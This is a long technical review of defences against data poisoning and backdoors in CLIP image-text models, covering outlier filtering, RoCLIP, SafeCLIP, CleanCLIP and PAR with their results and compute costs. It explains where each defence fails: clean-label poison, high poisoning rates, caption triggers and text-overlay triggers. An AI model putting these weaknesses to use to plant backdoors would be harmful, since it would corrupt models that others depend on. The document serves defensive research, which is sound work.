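In the same tests, another defence, UBT, blocked most attacks on a pretrained model without lowering accuracy by 40 points. UBT looks for suspect pairs, then trains the poisoned model to forget what it learned from them. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 58%, and every attack succeeded less than 5% of the time except BadCLIP++, which still succeeded 98.7% of the time.

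The filtering results are harder to compare because Liang and colleagues report only detection rates, not results for models retrained on the filtered data. DAO flagged 68% to 94% of the poison in the six attacks above, which would leave between 85 and 474 of the 1,500 planted pairs. Bansal and colleagues created a working backdoor with only 75. Liang and colleagues also don't report what share of clean pairs DAO flagged, and the detection rates mean little without it.

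They also changed the detector's settings, using the 64th-nearest neighbour instead of the 16th and a batch size of 128 instead of 2,048. If they searched for neighbours within each batch, about half the images in the batch would be closer than the 64th-nearest neighbour, and the score would no longer measure how isolated an image is from its surroundings.

Their results for VDC, which filters pairs using a model's answers to questions about each image, are more informative because they include the clean pairs. Even with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than the one in the original VDC experiments, VDC wrongly flagged 20% to 29% of the clean pairs, not much better than the 31% that Li and colleagues found. It caught only 58% of the BadCLIP++ poison. So far, using a better question-answering model has done little to make VDC suitable for web captions.

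## Poisoning rates and attacks at which each approach fails

Every defence relies on some difference between poisoned and clean pairs. Outlier scores work only if poisoned images are isolated, and SafeCLIP's selection works only if those images match their captions poorly. An attacker can weaken these differences by planting more poisoned pairs or choosing them differently.

### When poison stops being rare

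An image's outlier score depends on its nearest neighbours in a batch, so it also depends on how many other poisoned images the batch contains. Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the patch attack on CC3M from 0.01% to 10% and measured the AUC of each score.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs in a batch of 2,048 | k-distance | SLOF | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
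| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 100% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 0.0% |

The k-distance, SLOF and DAO detect poisoned samples almost perfectly at poisoning rates up to 5%. This is surprising, because at 5% a patched image shares its batch with about 100 other patched images, and its sixteen nearest neighbours are probably all patched. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the scores still work at that rate.

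At a 10% poisoning rate, SLOF and DAO do much worse than the k-distance. Both compare an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours. If the neighbours are patched too, the distances are similar and the ratio is close to 1, as it is for a clean image. Using the k-distance alone avoids this comparison, so it can still flag a cluster that is looser than the clean data around it.

Raising $k$ to 256 solves the problem because the 256th-nearest neighbour has to lie outside a cluster of 205 images. For a poisoning rate $p$ and a batch of $B$ pairs, the search reaches beyond the cluster whenever

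$$
k > pB
$$

With $B = 2048$, that guarantees success up to a poisoning rate of 12.5% for $k = 256$, but only 0.8% for $k = 16$. This assumes that an image's neighbours are mostly other images, although the batch's captions also count as reference points. In a separate test, the three scores were about equally accurate for every $k$ between 16 and 256, so $k = 256$ looks like the safer default.

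Huang and colleagues still prefer 16 because they consider rates above 5% unrealistic. They put the cost of poisoning even 0.1% of a web dataset at $10,000. That 5% limit is reasonable for a large crawl, but a single supplier could easily provide more than 5% of a small dataset.

A high AUC also offers less protection when more of the data is poisoned. At a 10% poisoning rate, CC3M would contain about 230,000 poisoned pairs. If a filter removes the 10% of pairs it scores as most suspicious but misses $m$ poisoned ones, it must remove $m$ clean pairs instead. Each of those clean pairs is ranked as more suspicious than each of the missed poisoned pairs, which makes at least $m^2$ ranking errors. An AUC of 99.98% allows about 95 million such errors, so up to 9,800 poisoned pairs could survive. Huang and colleagues did not retrain a model at this poisoning rate.

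They also did not test rates below 0.01%, although Bansal and colleagues' backdoor worked at 0.0025%. Poisoned samples that rare should be even more isolated if the scoring model has learned the trigger.

Other detectors have trouble when there is too little poison. TraceGuard missed BadCLIP++ at poisoning rates below 5%. CASCADE, by Chen and colleagues, uses the 100 worst-matched image-caption pairs as examples of poison. In their tests at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 92 to 98 of those pairs were poisoned. At 0.01%, poisoned pairs would be fifty times rarer, so there would be about two for every two to eight clean pairs that match equally badly, and the examples would probably be mostly clean pairs with bad captions.

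### SafeCLIP at 0.5%

SafeCLIP's developers give two accounts of what happens at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Yang and colleagues say in their paper's closing remarks that the warm-up could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones at that rate. But they also report a test in which SafeCLIP stopped a patch backdoor at 0.5%. These are the attack success rates from that set of tests:

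| Attack and dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, MSCOCO | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Targeted poisoning, 1 million pairs from CC3M | 0% | 6.25% | not tested |
| Patch, MSCOCO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, 1 million pairs from CC3M | 0% | 0% | no result given |

The paper doesn't reconcile the two accounts, but both can be true. The first is about how well the selection step works, and the second is about whether the finished model has a backdoor. SafeCLIP also uses augmentation, which by itself stopped a patch backdoor almost completely in the RoCLIP ablation. The backdoor could therefore fail even if many patched images entered the safe set.

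Dataset size may also matter. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, MSCOCO's 80,000 pairs include only 400 poisoned pairs, fewer than the 1,000 in the million-pair dataset at 0.1%. At 0.5%, the million-pair dataset would have 5,000 poisoned pairs, which reinforce one another during the slow CLIP epoch. The result for that case is missing, and the warm-up may have failed there.

In Zhang and colleagues' retest, with 0.5% of a million image-text pairs poisoned, SafeCLIP still stopped the patch attack, and the blended-image attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time. On MSCOCO, however, the blended-image attack succeeded 36.7% of the time, so the patch result there is weak evidence of how SafeCLIP handles other triggers.

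Yang and colleagues suggest that a small set of clean pairs would let SafeCLIP withstand much higher poisoning rates, but they don't test this. Even at a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, three triggers still worked more than half the time in the head-to-head test. The choice of trigger seems to matter at least as much as the amount of poison.

RoCLIP's resistance to 1% poison applies only to targeted attacks, and some backdoors got past it at 0.5%.

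### Clean-label attacks

In a clean-label attack, a patched photo with a caption about bananas shows a banana, so the image matches its caption and the photo is less isolated.

SafeCLIP's selection step fails to detect clean-label poison, with an AUC of 46.9% on CC3M, 40.9% on CC12M and 44.7% on RedCaps. It rated the poisoned pairs slightly safer than average, probably because a caption that names the main object in a photo matches it better than a typical web caption does. Any other test that relies on a mismatch between image and caption has the same weakness.

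Outlier scores lose only part of their signal against clean-label poison, because the shared patch still separates the poisoned photos from other banana photos. Little signal remains on the transformer, where catching 95% of the poison would require discarding 79% of the clean pairs with SLOF or 84% with the k-distance. That may be partly because the attack rarely worked on that encoder.

RoCLIP's caption pool offers little protection here either, which leaves augmentation to do most of the work.

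Clean-label attacks have so far done less damage to defended models than these results suggest. In the head-to-head test, the attack never worked after filtering or against RoCLIP, and it worked 19.9% of the time against SafeCLIP. This is probably because the photo already shows the banana described in the caption, so the model can match the two with less reliance on the patch. The attack would then need more poisoned pairs to work, and a filter could miss some of them and still stop it.

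That comparison covers only a small patch. Huang and colleagues did not test a clean-label attack with a colour filter or a blended image, which cropping can't remove and which would be harder for both robust methods to handle. Such an attack is realistic because someone who buys an expired domain can change the images but not the captions.

### What the adaptive tests leave out

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows how the defence works. All three methods were tested against such attacks, but each method's own developers designed them, and none of the tests is very demanding.

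Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who changed the training loss to evade the detector. The attack failed and lowered the model's clean accuracy from 17.0% to 15.9%. They argue that an attacker would have to make the poison look ordinary in every possible batch, which is computationally infeasible. But even clean images look unusual in some batches, so the poison only has to look ordinary as often as they do.

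A more relevant test would change only the poisoned data. Liang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Their BadCLIP++ attack evaded the DAO detector more often than simple triggers did, but they had also changed the detector's settings.

Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP against attacks whose target class resembles the planted image, but they used only eight pairs of categories. Even if every attack failed, the result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of 37%. The test also leaves out attackers who try to get around the augmentation that provides much of RoCLIP's protection.

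The SafeCLIP paper considers two adaptive attacks but runs only one, which plants clean-label poison to exploit the single-modality loss. It argues against the other without testing it. That attack comes from semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The attacker plants a series of images that changes gradually from an image of the target class to the image the attacker wants misclassified, and the model passes the label along the series.

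Yang and colleagues argue that images near one end of the attack's chain are harmless and those near the other end are a weak form of targeted poisoning. This argument considers each image separately, but the attack depends on the links between neighbouring images. SafeCLIP's single-modality loss pulls neighbouring images together, and most images initially train without their captions, much like unlabelled data. The attack may still fail against SafeCLIP, but an experiment would be stronger evidence than this argument.

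### Poisoned captions

Most of this research assumes that the attacker alters images. *ToxicTextCLIP* tests attacks through captions, including some triggered by a word or sentence in a text query. The victim models were ResNet-50s trained for ten epochs on a million pairs from CC3M or from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photos.

Neither robust training method gave adequate protection. Without a defence, attacks on individual images succeeded 96% of the time on CC3M and 92% on YFCC. RoCLIP reduced this to 71% and 75%, and SafeCLIP to 64% and 54%. Queries containing a text trigger returned an image of the attacker's chosen class first 71% to 99% of the time without a defence, 26% to 91% with RoCLIP and 24% to 61% with SafeCLIP.

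SafeCLIP's result is worse than it looks. If the researchers ran the method as published, the safe set would contain only about a fifth of the data ten epochs after warm-up, so the poisoned pairs must have been among the best-matched ones. The researchers don't report the clean accuracy of the defended models.

*ToxicTextCLIP* includes no test of outlier filtering. Huang and colleagues' detector scores only images, so it could easily miss poison whose distinguishing feature is in the caption. A defender could score captions in the same way, but Huang and colleagues did not try this. Li and colleagues tested their own version of the detector and found that it caught none of this poison. In their tests, filtering with TraceGuard didn't weaken the attack either. Filtering therefore has no clear advantage over robust training against these attacks.

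### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

Huang and colleagues justify filtering partly by citing a theoretical result that detecting poison and training robustly are equivalent "under mild assumptions". The result, from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), relies on assumptions that are not mild for CLIP.

They study a classifier with two classes. The attacker takes examples of one class, applies a patch that doesn't change what they really are, and labels them as the other class. For a classifier $h$ and a dataset $S$, the robust loss is

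$$
\mathcal{L}(h, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\sup_{\text{patch}} \mathbf{1}\{h(\text{patch}(x)) \ne y\}\right]
$$

The robust loss is the share of examples that $h$ gets wrong under the worst patch the attacker could choose. A classifier with a low robust loss on clean data has no usable backdoor.

The equivalence consists of two theorems:

- **Filtering gives robust training.** Suppose at most a third of the data is poisoned. If a filter keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, and some classifier has a robust loss of about $\varepsilon$ on everything it keeps, then the learner can find a classifier that is robust on new data.
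- **Robust training gives filtering.** Suppose at most a sixth of the data is poisoned. If a training method produces a robust classifier even when twice that share is poisoned, then the learner can use it to build a filter that works.

The intuition for the second theorem is that a robust classifier is unaffected by the patch and predicts a planted example's true class. That prediction differs from the planted label, so the learner can discard the example.

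Both theorems require enough clean data, with $\varepsilon$ at most 0.1. They also assume that a perfect classifier exists, that the learner knows which patches are possible and can minimise the robust loss on a finite dataset, and that the robust loss has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how complex a set of classifiers is). CLIP satisfies few of these conditions, because web captions contain many errors and the defender doesn't know the trigger. The framework also doesn't cover clean-label attacks.

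Even where its assumptions hold, the first theorem requires the learner to minimise the robust loss after filtering, so it does not support filtering followed by ordinary training. The closest match in the CLIP experiments is the filtered model with the extra nearest-neighbour loss, although that loss is not the robust loss in the theorem. This model was also the most secure in the head-to-head test.

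The equivalence means that, under these assumptions, if no filter can find the planted examples, no training method can reliably resist them either. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem of identifying poison by choosing robust training. The theorems don't establish which approach reduces accuracy less, or whether filtering with DAO works better than training with SafeCLIP.

In Manoj and Blum's framework, a low poisoning rate doesn't make a dataset safe, because the number of planted examples needed for a feasible attack doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. Carlini and Terzis's experiments on datasets of up to 3 million pairs are consistent with this. Outlier scores, however, depend on the poisoning rate, so a larger dataset makes the same planted pairs more isolated without weakening the attack.

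### Why every defence needs an assumption about the attacker

A backdoor trigger is a visual feature that predicts a label, and ordinary training data contains many such features. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, triggers are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the modified dataset then tended to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another image. Adding a tennis ball to an image can likewise make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet predict "tennis ball". The birthday cake in CC3M is a similar case. A detector that flags the hats would need a criterion that distinguishes them from the tennis balls.

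Detection can work very well, as Huang and colleagues' results show, but each detector works only against attacks that fit the assumption behind it. Outlier detectors rely on poisoned samples occupying their own region of the representation space. Khaddaj and colleagues tested three such detectors on supervised classifiers with 1.5% of the data poisoned. In one attack, accuracy on triggered images was still only 20% to 31% after filtering, compared with about 86% on clean images. They also cite earlier work in which attackers who knew about this type of defence evaded it.

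Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. (For the output, they use the margin by which the model favours the given label.) The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

$$
s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)
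$$

The assumption that the planted trigger has the strongest effect of any feature follows from what the attacker wants. If another feature had a stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

Estimating these effects required training 100,000 small models for each attack on random subsets of CIFAR-10, and that much training rules the method out for CLIP. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data, or 20% in one case, and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to within a point of accuracy on clean ones. This held for all eight attacks tested, four of them clean-label. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

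This method is also sensitive to the poisoning rate. In one attack with 5% poison, half the dataset already contained so many planted examples that adding another had almost no effect. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUC of the strength estimate fell to 60.9%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUC to 99.3%.

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, the choice between filtering and robust training depends on which method's assumption an attacker would find harder to break, because neither stops backdoors in general. Combining two defences adds little if they share an assumption. A similarity filter followed by SafeCLIP would add little against clean-label poison, which would get past both because they each rely on poisoned captions not fitting their images. Outlier filtering followed by training with augmentation relies on two different assumptions,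 that the poisoned samples are isolated and that their trigger is fragile.

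## Compute, access to data and the number of models to be trained

For a single model, filter-and-retrain usually takes more compute than robust training because the developer trains twice. The extra run saves compute overall only if the developer then trains several models on the cleaned data.

### What each approach costs on CC3M

Huang and colleagues say that their detector can clean CC3M in 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour, but this covers only the detection pass. Training the model that supplies the representations takes about 100 A100-hours, and retraining on the remaining data takes up to 100 more, for a total of up to about 200 GPU-hours.

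Detection takes little compute because it runs each pair through the encoders once, while training does so 30 times and also updates the weights. Detection also compares each image with only one random batch, so its compute grows in proportion to the dataset's size, rather than with the square of that size as it would if every image were compared with every other. Some other detectors are much slower. On the same four GPUs, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours, or about 45 GPU-hours, which is nearly half of what a training run takes.

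RoCLIP needs only one training run. Yang and colleagues measured 538.7 seconds per epoch for RoCLIP and 506.0 for ordinary CLIP, an increase of about 6%. Without the caption pool, RoCLIP took 537.0 seconds, so nearly all of the increase comes from augmentation.

Yang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP adds about 30% to the total training time. In units of ordinary CLIP epochs, it adds five for warm-up, one for a CLIP epoch at a low learning rate, 0.35 for the first division into safe and risky pairs, and 0.1 for each later update. Over 32 epochs of main training, this comes to 9.55 extra epochs, or 29.84%, which is exactly the published figure. In a 48-epoch run, the length the team used in 2024, the same steps add 23%, or about 14% if the 48 epochs include the warm-up.

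The updates take little compute because SafeCLIP re-scores only the 30% of pairs that matched best in the previous epoch. On CC3M, the safe set grows beyond that 30% after about 12 epochs, and the pairs near its cutoff then have out-of-date scores. Re-scoring all pairs would probably take 0.35 of an epoch each time, as the first division does, and would raise the overhead of a 32-epoch run to about 55%.

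These percentages compare runs of equal length, but the published recipes train for different lengths, so the compute figures below are in epochs of ordinary CLIP training on the full dataset.

| Method | Length of run | Cost of the first model | Cost of each further model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | 24 epochs | 25 | 25 |
| SafeCLIP | 48 epochs | 55 to 59 | 55 to 59 |
| Removing 10% and retraining | 30 epochs, twice | 57 | 27 |

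With these recipes, training one filtered model takes about as much compute as training one SafeCLIP model, and each additional filtered model takes half as much. RoCLIP needs the least compute for a single model, but its training run is short partly for security, since longer training makes the attack more likely to succeed.

### How many models make filtering cheaper

For runs of equal length, let an ordinary training run on all the data cost 1. Suppose that producing the suspicion scores costs $s$, that the filter removes a share $f$ of the data, and that a robust run costs $c$. If cost is proportional to the amount of data, filtering is cheaper for $n$ models when

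$$
s + (1-f)\,n < c\,n, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{s}{c-(1-f)}
$$

If the first run is a full one ($s = 1$) and filtering removes 10% of the data, training $n$ models with filtering takes the compute of $1 + 0.9n$ full runs, ignoring the detection pass. SafeCLIP takes $1.3n$, so filtering breaks even at 2.5 models and uses less compute for three or more. RoCLIP takes $1.06n$, so filtering breaks even at 6.25 models and uses less compute for seven or more.

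The result is sensitive to the assumptions, especially for RoCLIP, because its overhead is so small.

| Situation | Cheaper than SafeCLIP from | Cheaper than RoCLIP from |
|---|---|---|
| Full first run, 10% removed | 3 models | 7 models |
| Only 5% removed | 3 models | 10 models |
| 10% removed, but retraining takes as many steps as before | 4 models | 17 models |
| Scoring model costs a quarter of a full run | 1 model | 2 models |
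| A suitable scoring model already exists | 1 model | 1 model |

If SafeCLIP's overhead is 23%, as in the longer run, filtering roughly ties with it at three models and is cheaper from the fourth.

The third row matters because a developer with a fixed compute budget may use the compute saved by training on a smaller dataset for extra passes through the remaining data. Each retrained model then takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one.

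Developers often already have the scoring model because they trained on the dataset before they began to suspect it. In that case, filtering adds only the detection pass and the new training run. The scoring model must have been trained on the suspect pairs, so an unrelated public model won't work.

When the final model is large, using a small scoring model, such as the ResNet-50 that Huang and colleagues recommend for detection, can save compute. If the final model takes ten times as much compute to train as the scoring model, scoring adds only a tenth of a final training run, and filtering takes less compute than either robust method even for one model.

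The count $n$ should cover every full training run on the data, including runs for other model sizes and for tuning the settings. It will usually be smaller for a team that expects to train and release one model than for one that will reuse the dataset for years.

This calculation covers plain filtering, which left two of nine attacks partly working in the head-to-head test. The version with the extra nearest-neighbour loss stopped all nine, but it computes two losses for every pair. Yang and colleagues' timings show that an epoch of single-modality training takes about as long as an ordinary one, so the extra loss could nearly double the compute needed for retraining, bringing the total to $1 + 1.8n$. Filtering would then never use less compute than SafeCLIP.

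### Costs and evidence at hundreds of millions of pairs

Training a ResNet-50 CLIP model at the scale of OpenAI's original would cost roughly $37,000, based on Huang and colleagues' figures and an assumed rental price of $2 per A100-hour. They used 100 GPU-hours for 30 passes through 2.3 million pairs, or 69 million pairs processed. OpenAI's recipe of 32 passes through 400 million pairs processes 12.8 billion, which would take about 18,500 A100-hours at the same speed. Training would take fewer hours on newer chips and many more with larger encoders.

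For one model at that scale, filter-and-retrain would take about 11,000 more GPU-hours than SafeCLIP and 15,500 more than RoCLIP. A university group may not have that much compute to spare, but a company that routinely trains such models probably would.

No one has published a test showing whether any of these defences works in a full training run on 400 million pairs. Huang and colleagues tested detection on about 12 million pairs, where each model took 400 GPU-hours to train, but they retrained only on CC3M. CC3M, which is less than a hundredth of that size, was also the largest training set used for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. Several teams have attacked models that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs, but they added the poison in a short fine-tuning run afterwards.

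The robust methods would also need changes at that scale. A pool of 2% of the captions would hold 8 million. With 1,024 numbers in each representation, finding the nearest caption to one image would take about 8 billion multiplications, more than a ResNet-50 needs to process the image. RoCLIP's overhead would be well above 6% unless the developer capped the pool. A cap might be safe, because the pool's size made no difference to security in the small-scale ablation.

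SafeCLIP's schedule depends on the number of epochs, and developers often make fewer passes through very large datasets. In a run with ten epochs of main training, the warm-up and updates would add about 74% to the compute. The safe set would grow by only about ten percentage points, so main training would never use most of the captions. A developer would have to redesign the schedule around training steps and test it again.

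Filtering could take less compute relative to robust training if the scoring model trained on only a sample of the data. If an attacker had poisoned 0.01% of 400 million pairs, a 1% sample would contain about 400 poisoned pairs, more than Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor, and the resulting model could then score the whole dataset. But if the attacker had planted only 400 pairs in total, the sample would contain about four, too few for the scoring model to learn the trigger. The developer doesn't know how many pairs were poisoned, so training the scoring model on a sample risks missing the attack.

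### Who is able to use each approach

Dataset publishers don't control how others train on their data, so filtering is the only one of the two approaches available to them. It is also efficient, because one scoring run serves everyone who uses the data. Publishing the scores would let each user choose a cutoff, but it would also let an attacker see which planted pairs the detector had caught. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the images may change after scoring, so users also need integrity checks.

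A developer who has the data and runs the training can use either approach, or both. Public model repositories have made it common to download a finished model instead, and someone who has only the model can't filter its training data or change how it was trained. Their remaining option is to repair the model by training it a little further on clean data.

### CleanCLIP and the cost of repair

Bansal and colleagues introduced this kind of repair for CLIP in 2023 with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the poisoned model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs for ten epochs. It minimises the ordinary CLIP loss plus a single-modality loss on augmented images and captions, with equal weights by default. The CLIP loss preserves the link between images and captions, which was largely lost when the team used single-modality losses alone.

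The aim is for the model to represent a triggered image by its real content again. Bansal and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet images by computing the squared distance between the representations of each image with and without a blended trigger. The distance averaged 0.4 in a clean model (a cosine similarity of 0.8) and 1.62 in the poisoned model (a similarity of 0.19). CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57, and supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder on labelled data reduced it to 0.71. A developer who already plans to adapt the model to one labelled task may therefore weaken the backdoor by doing so.

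Repair depends on clean fine-tuning data. When Bansal and colleagues used the same losses during the original training on poisoned data, the patch, blended and warping attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

Repair takes very little compute. The most recent work trains on 250,000 pairs for ten epochs, so it processes 2.5 million in total, about one five-thousandth of the number in OpenAI's recipe. At Huang and colleagues' training speed, that would take roughly four A100-hours, plus somewhat more for the added losses.

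### Perturb and Recover

In *Perturb and Recover* (first posted in 2024, published in 2026), Singh, Croce and Hein argue that CleanCLIP depends too much on its augmentations, which include strong distortions that resemble the random-noise triggers in earlier tests. The team designed triggers that resemble these distortions less, such as coloured stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked" laid over the image. CleanCLIP could remove blended stripes once the team added stripes to its augmentations, but it still failed on the text. A defender doesn't know the trigger and can't add every possible one to the augmentations.

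Their own method, PAR, pushes the model away from its poisoned state without targeting any kind of trigger. Let $z_n^I$ be the current representation of image $n$ and $\bar{z}_n^I$ its representation in the original poisoned model. The average squared distance between them over a batch of $N$ images is

$$
S_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert z_n^I - \bar{z}_n^I\rVert_2^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\langle z_n^I, \bar{z}_n^I\rangle
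$$

$S_T$ is the same quantity for the captions. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_I \le \theta]\,S_I + \mathbf{1}[S_T \le \theta]\,S_T\Big)
$$

The subtracted term rewards distance from the poisoned model until the distance passes a threshold $\theta$, then switches off. The CLIP loss restores the match between clean images and captions. Singh and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2.15. A distance of 2 means the old and new representations are perpendicular on average, so this setting moves the representations a long way. In the run they plotted, the CLIP loss rose sharply at first and then recovered, while attack success fell.

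This objective does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears, so the case for PAR rests on experiments. If both encoders rotated all their outputs in the same way, every representation would move but every similarity would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and the target caption.

The team tested it by fine-tuning OpenAI's ResNet-50 for five epochs on 400,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned CC3M pairs, then repairing the model with 250,000 other CC3M pairs. Each cell shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, then attack success.

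| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 57.5% / 99.2% | 53.0% / 14.5% | 53.3% / 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 57.6% / 99.8% | 53.0% / 62.3% | 53.0% / 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 57.7% / 99.4% | 53.4% / 19.5% | 53.6% / 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 57.6% / 95.6% | 53.1% / 61.8% | 53.5% / 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 57.4% / 85.7% | 52.9% / 48.7% | 52.9% / 10.3% |
| Blended text | 56.9% / 95.6% | 53.3% / 42.4% | 53.4% / 18.1% |
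| Warping | 57.7% / 99.2% | 52.9% / 0.0% | 54.4% / 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 58.6% / 98.8% | 53.8% / 40.1% | 53.4% / 30.4% |

PAR removed at least as much of the backdoor as CleanCLIP in every case, with about the same loss of accuracy. But it left four of the eight attacks working more than 10% of the time. Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 5.2 points, or about 7% of the model's accuracy, compared with about 2% for plain filtering on CC3M. Some of that loss probably comes from fine-tuning on CC3M, which is much narrower than OpenAI's data. RoCLIP, which the team adapted for fine-tuning, lowered accuracy by about ten points and left the noise patch working 75% of the time.

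A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy more. Singh and colleagues chose 2.15 so that PAR would match CleanCLIP's accuracy on the striped patch, which made the comparison fair. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a threshold this way.

The results on a transformer (ViT-B/32) were similar, with attack success on ImageNet between 0% and 50% after PAR. However, a defense that works for classification doesn't always work for other tasks. For the triangle trigger, PAR reduced attack success on ImageNet from 99.7% to 15.9%, but when the same model retrieved captions for MSCOCO images, a caption for the attacker's target still appeared among the top five 91.5% of the time.

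Repair may also be harder than these tests suggest, because the model learned each backdoor in a short fine-tuning run. A backdoor learned over a full training run could be harder to remove. The tests cover only backdoors. For targeted poisoning, Yang and colleagues note that the repair in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* used a clean dataset as large as the original training set.

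### When the original training makes repair fail

Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) report that CleanCLIP's success also depends on how the model was first trained, in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. They trained some models with the CLIP loss alone and others with an added single-modality loss, using poisoned sets of 3 million and 6 million pairs, then applied CleanCLIP to each model. It worked on the models trained with the CLIP loss alone, but even after extensive tuning it could not remove the backdoor from the others without a significant loss of accuracy.

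A likely reason is that a model trained with the single-modality loss already does well on it, so fine-tuning with the same loss changes the model little and leaves the backdoor in place.

Developers may not be able to rely on repair as a fallback. SafeCLIP and the most secure version of filtering both use single-modality losses, so CleanCLIP may be unable to remove a backdoor that gets past either of them. Someone who downloads a model should find out which losses its developer used before relying on CleanCLIP. PAR has no single-modality loss and might avoid the problem, but this needs to be tested separately.

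### Finding clean data for the repair

Repair needs far less data than training, but someone still has to check that the data is clean. Someone spending five seconds on each of 250,000 pairs would need about 350 hours and could still miss a subtle trigger. A few missed samples may not matter for PAR, which Singh and colleagues report still works when a little poison remains. Verma and colleagues found that CleanCLIP tolerates leftover poison only on models trained with the CLIP loss alone.

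As an alternative to real data, Singh and colleagues repaired the ViT-B/32 with pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions and images made by a text-to-image model. With 250,000 synthetic pairs, attack success for the striped patch fell to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs, but accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, attack success was 3.7% and accuracy was 48.0%. Singh and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight, although the poisoned model had scored 59.8% before the repair.

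A defender with labelled images for one task can try to reconstruct the trigger instead. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a way to do this for prompt-tuned CLIP models, which are adapted by learning the text prompts. The method searches for an image pattern that pushes inputs towards each class, picks the class with the most anomalous result, and fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images with that pattern added. This reduced attack success to below 10%.

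A developer who has the suspect dataset and a model trained on it, but lacks the compute for a second training run, could use outlier scores to choose data for repairing the model by fine-tuning. For the patch attack on CC3M, the detector's AUC of 99.86% implies that fewer than one of the 230 poisoned pairs would fall in the less suspicious half of the data. Fine-tuning on 250,000 pairs drawn from that half would take only a few GPU-hours. None of these teams tested the combination, and it would share the detector's weakness against clean-label poison.
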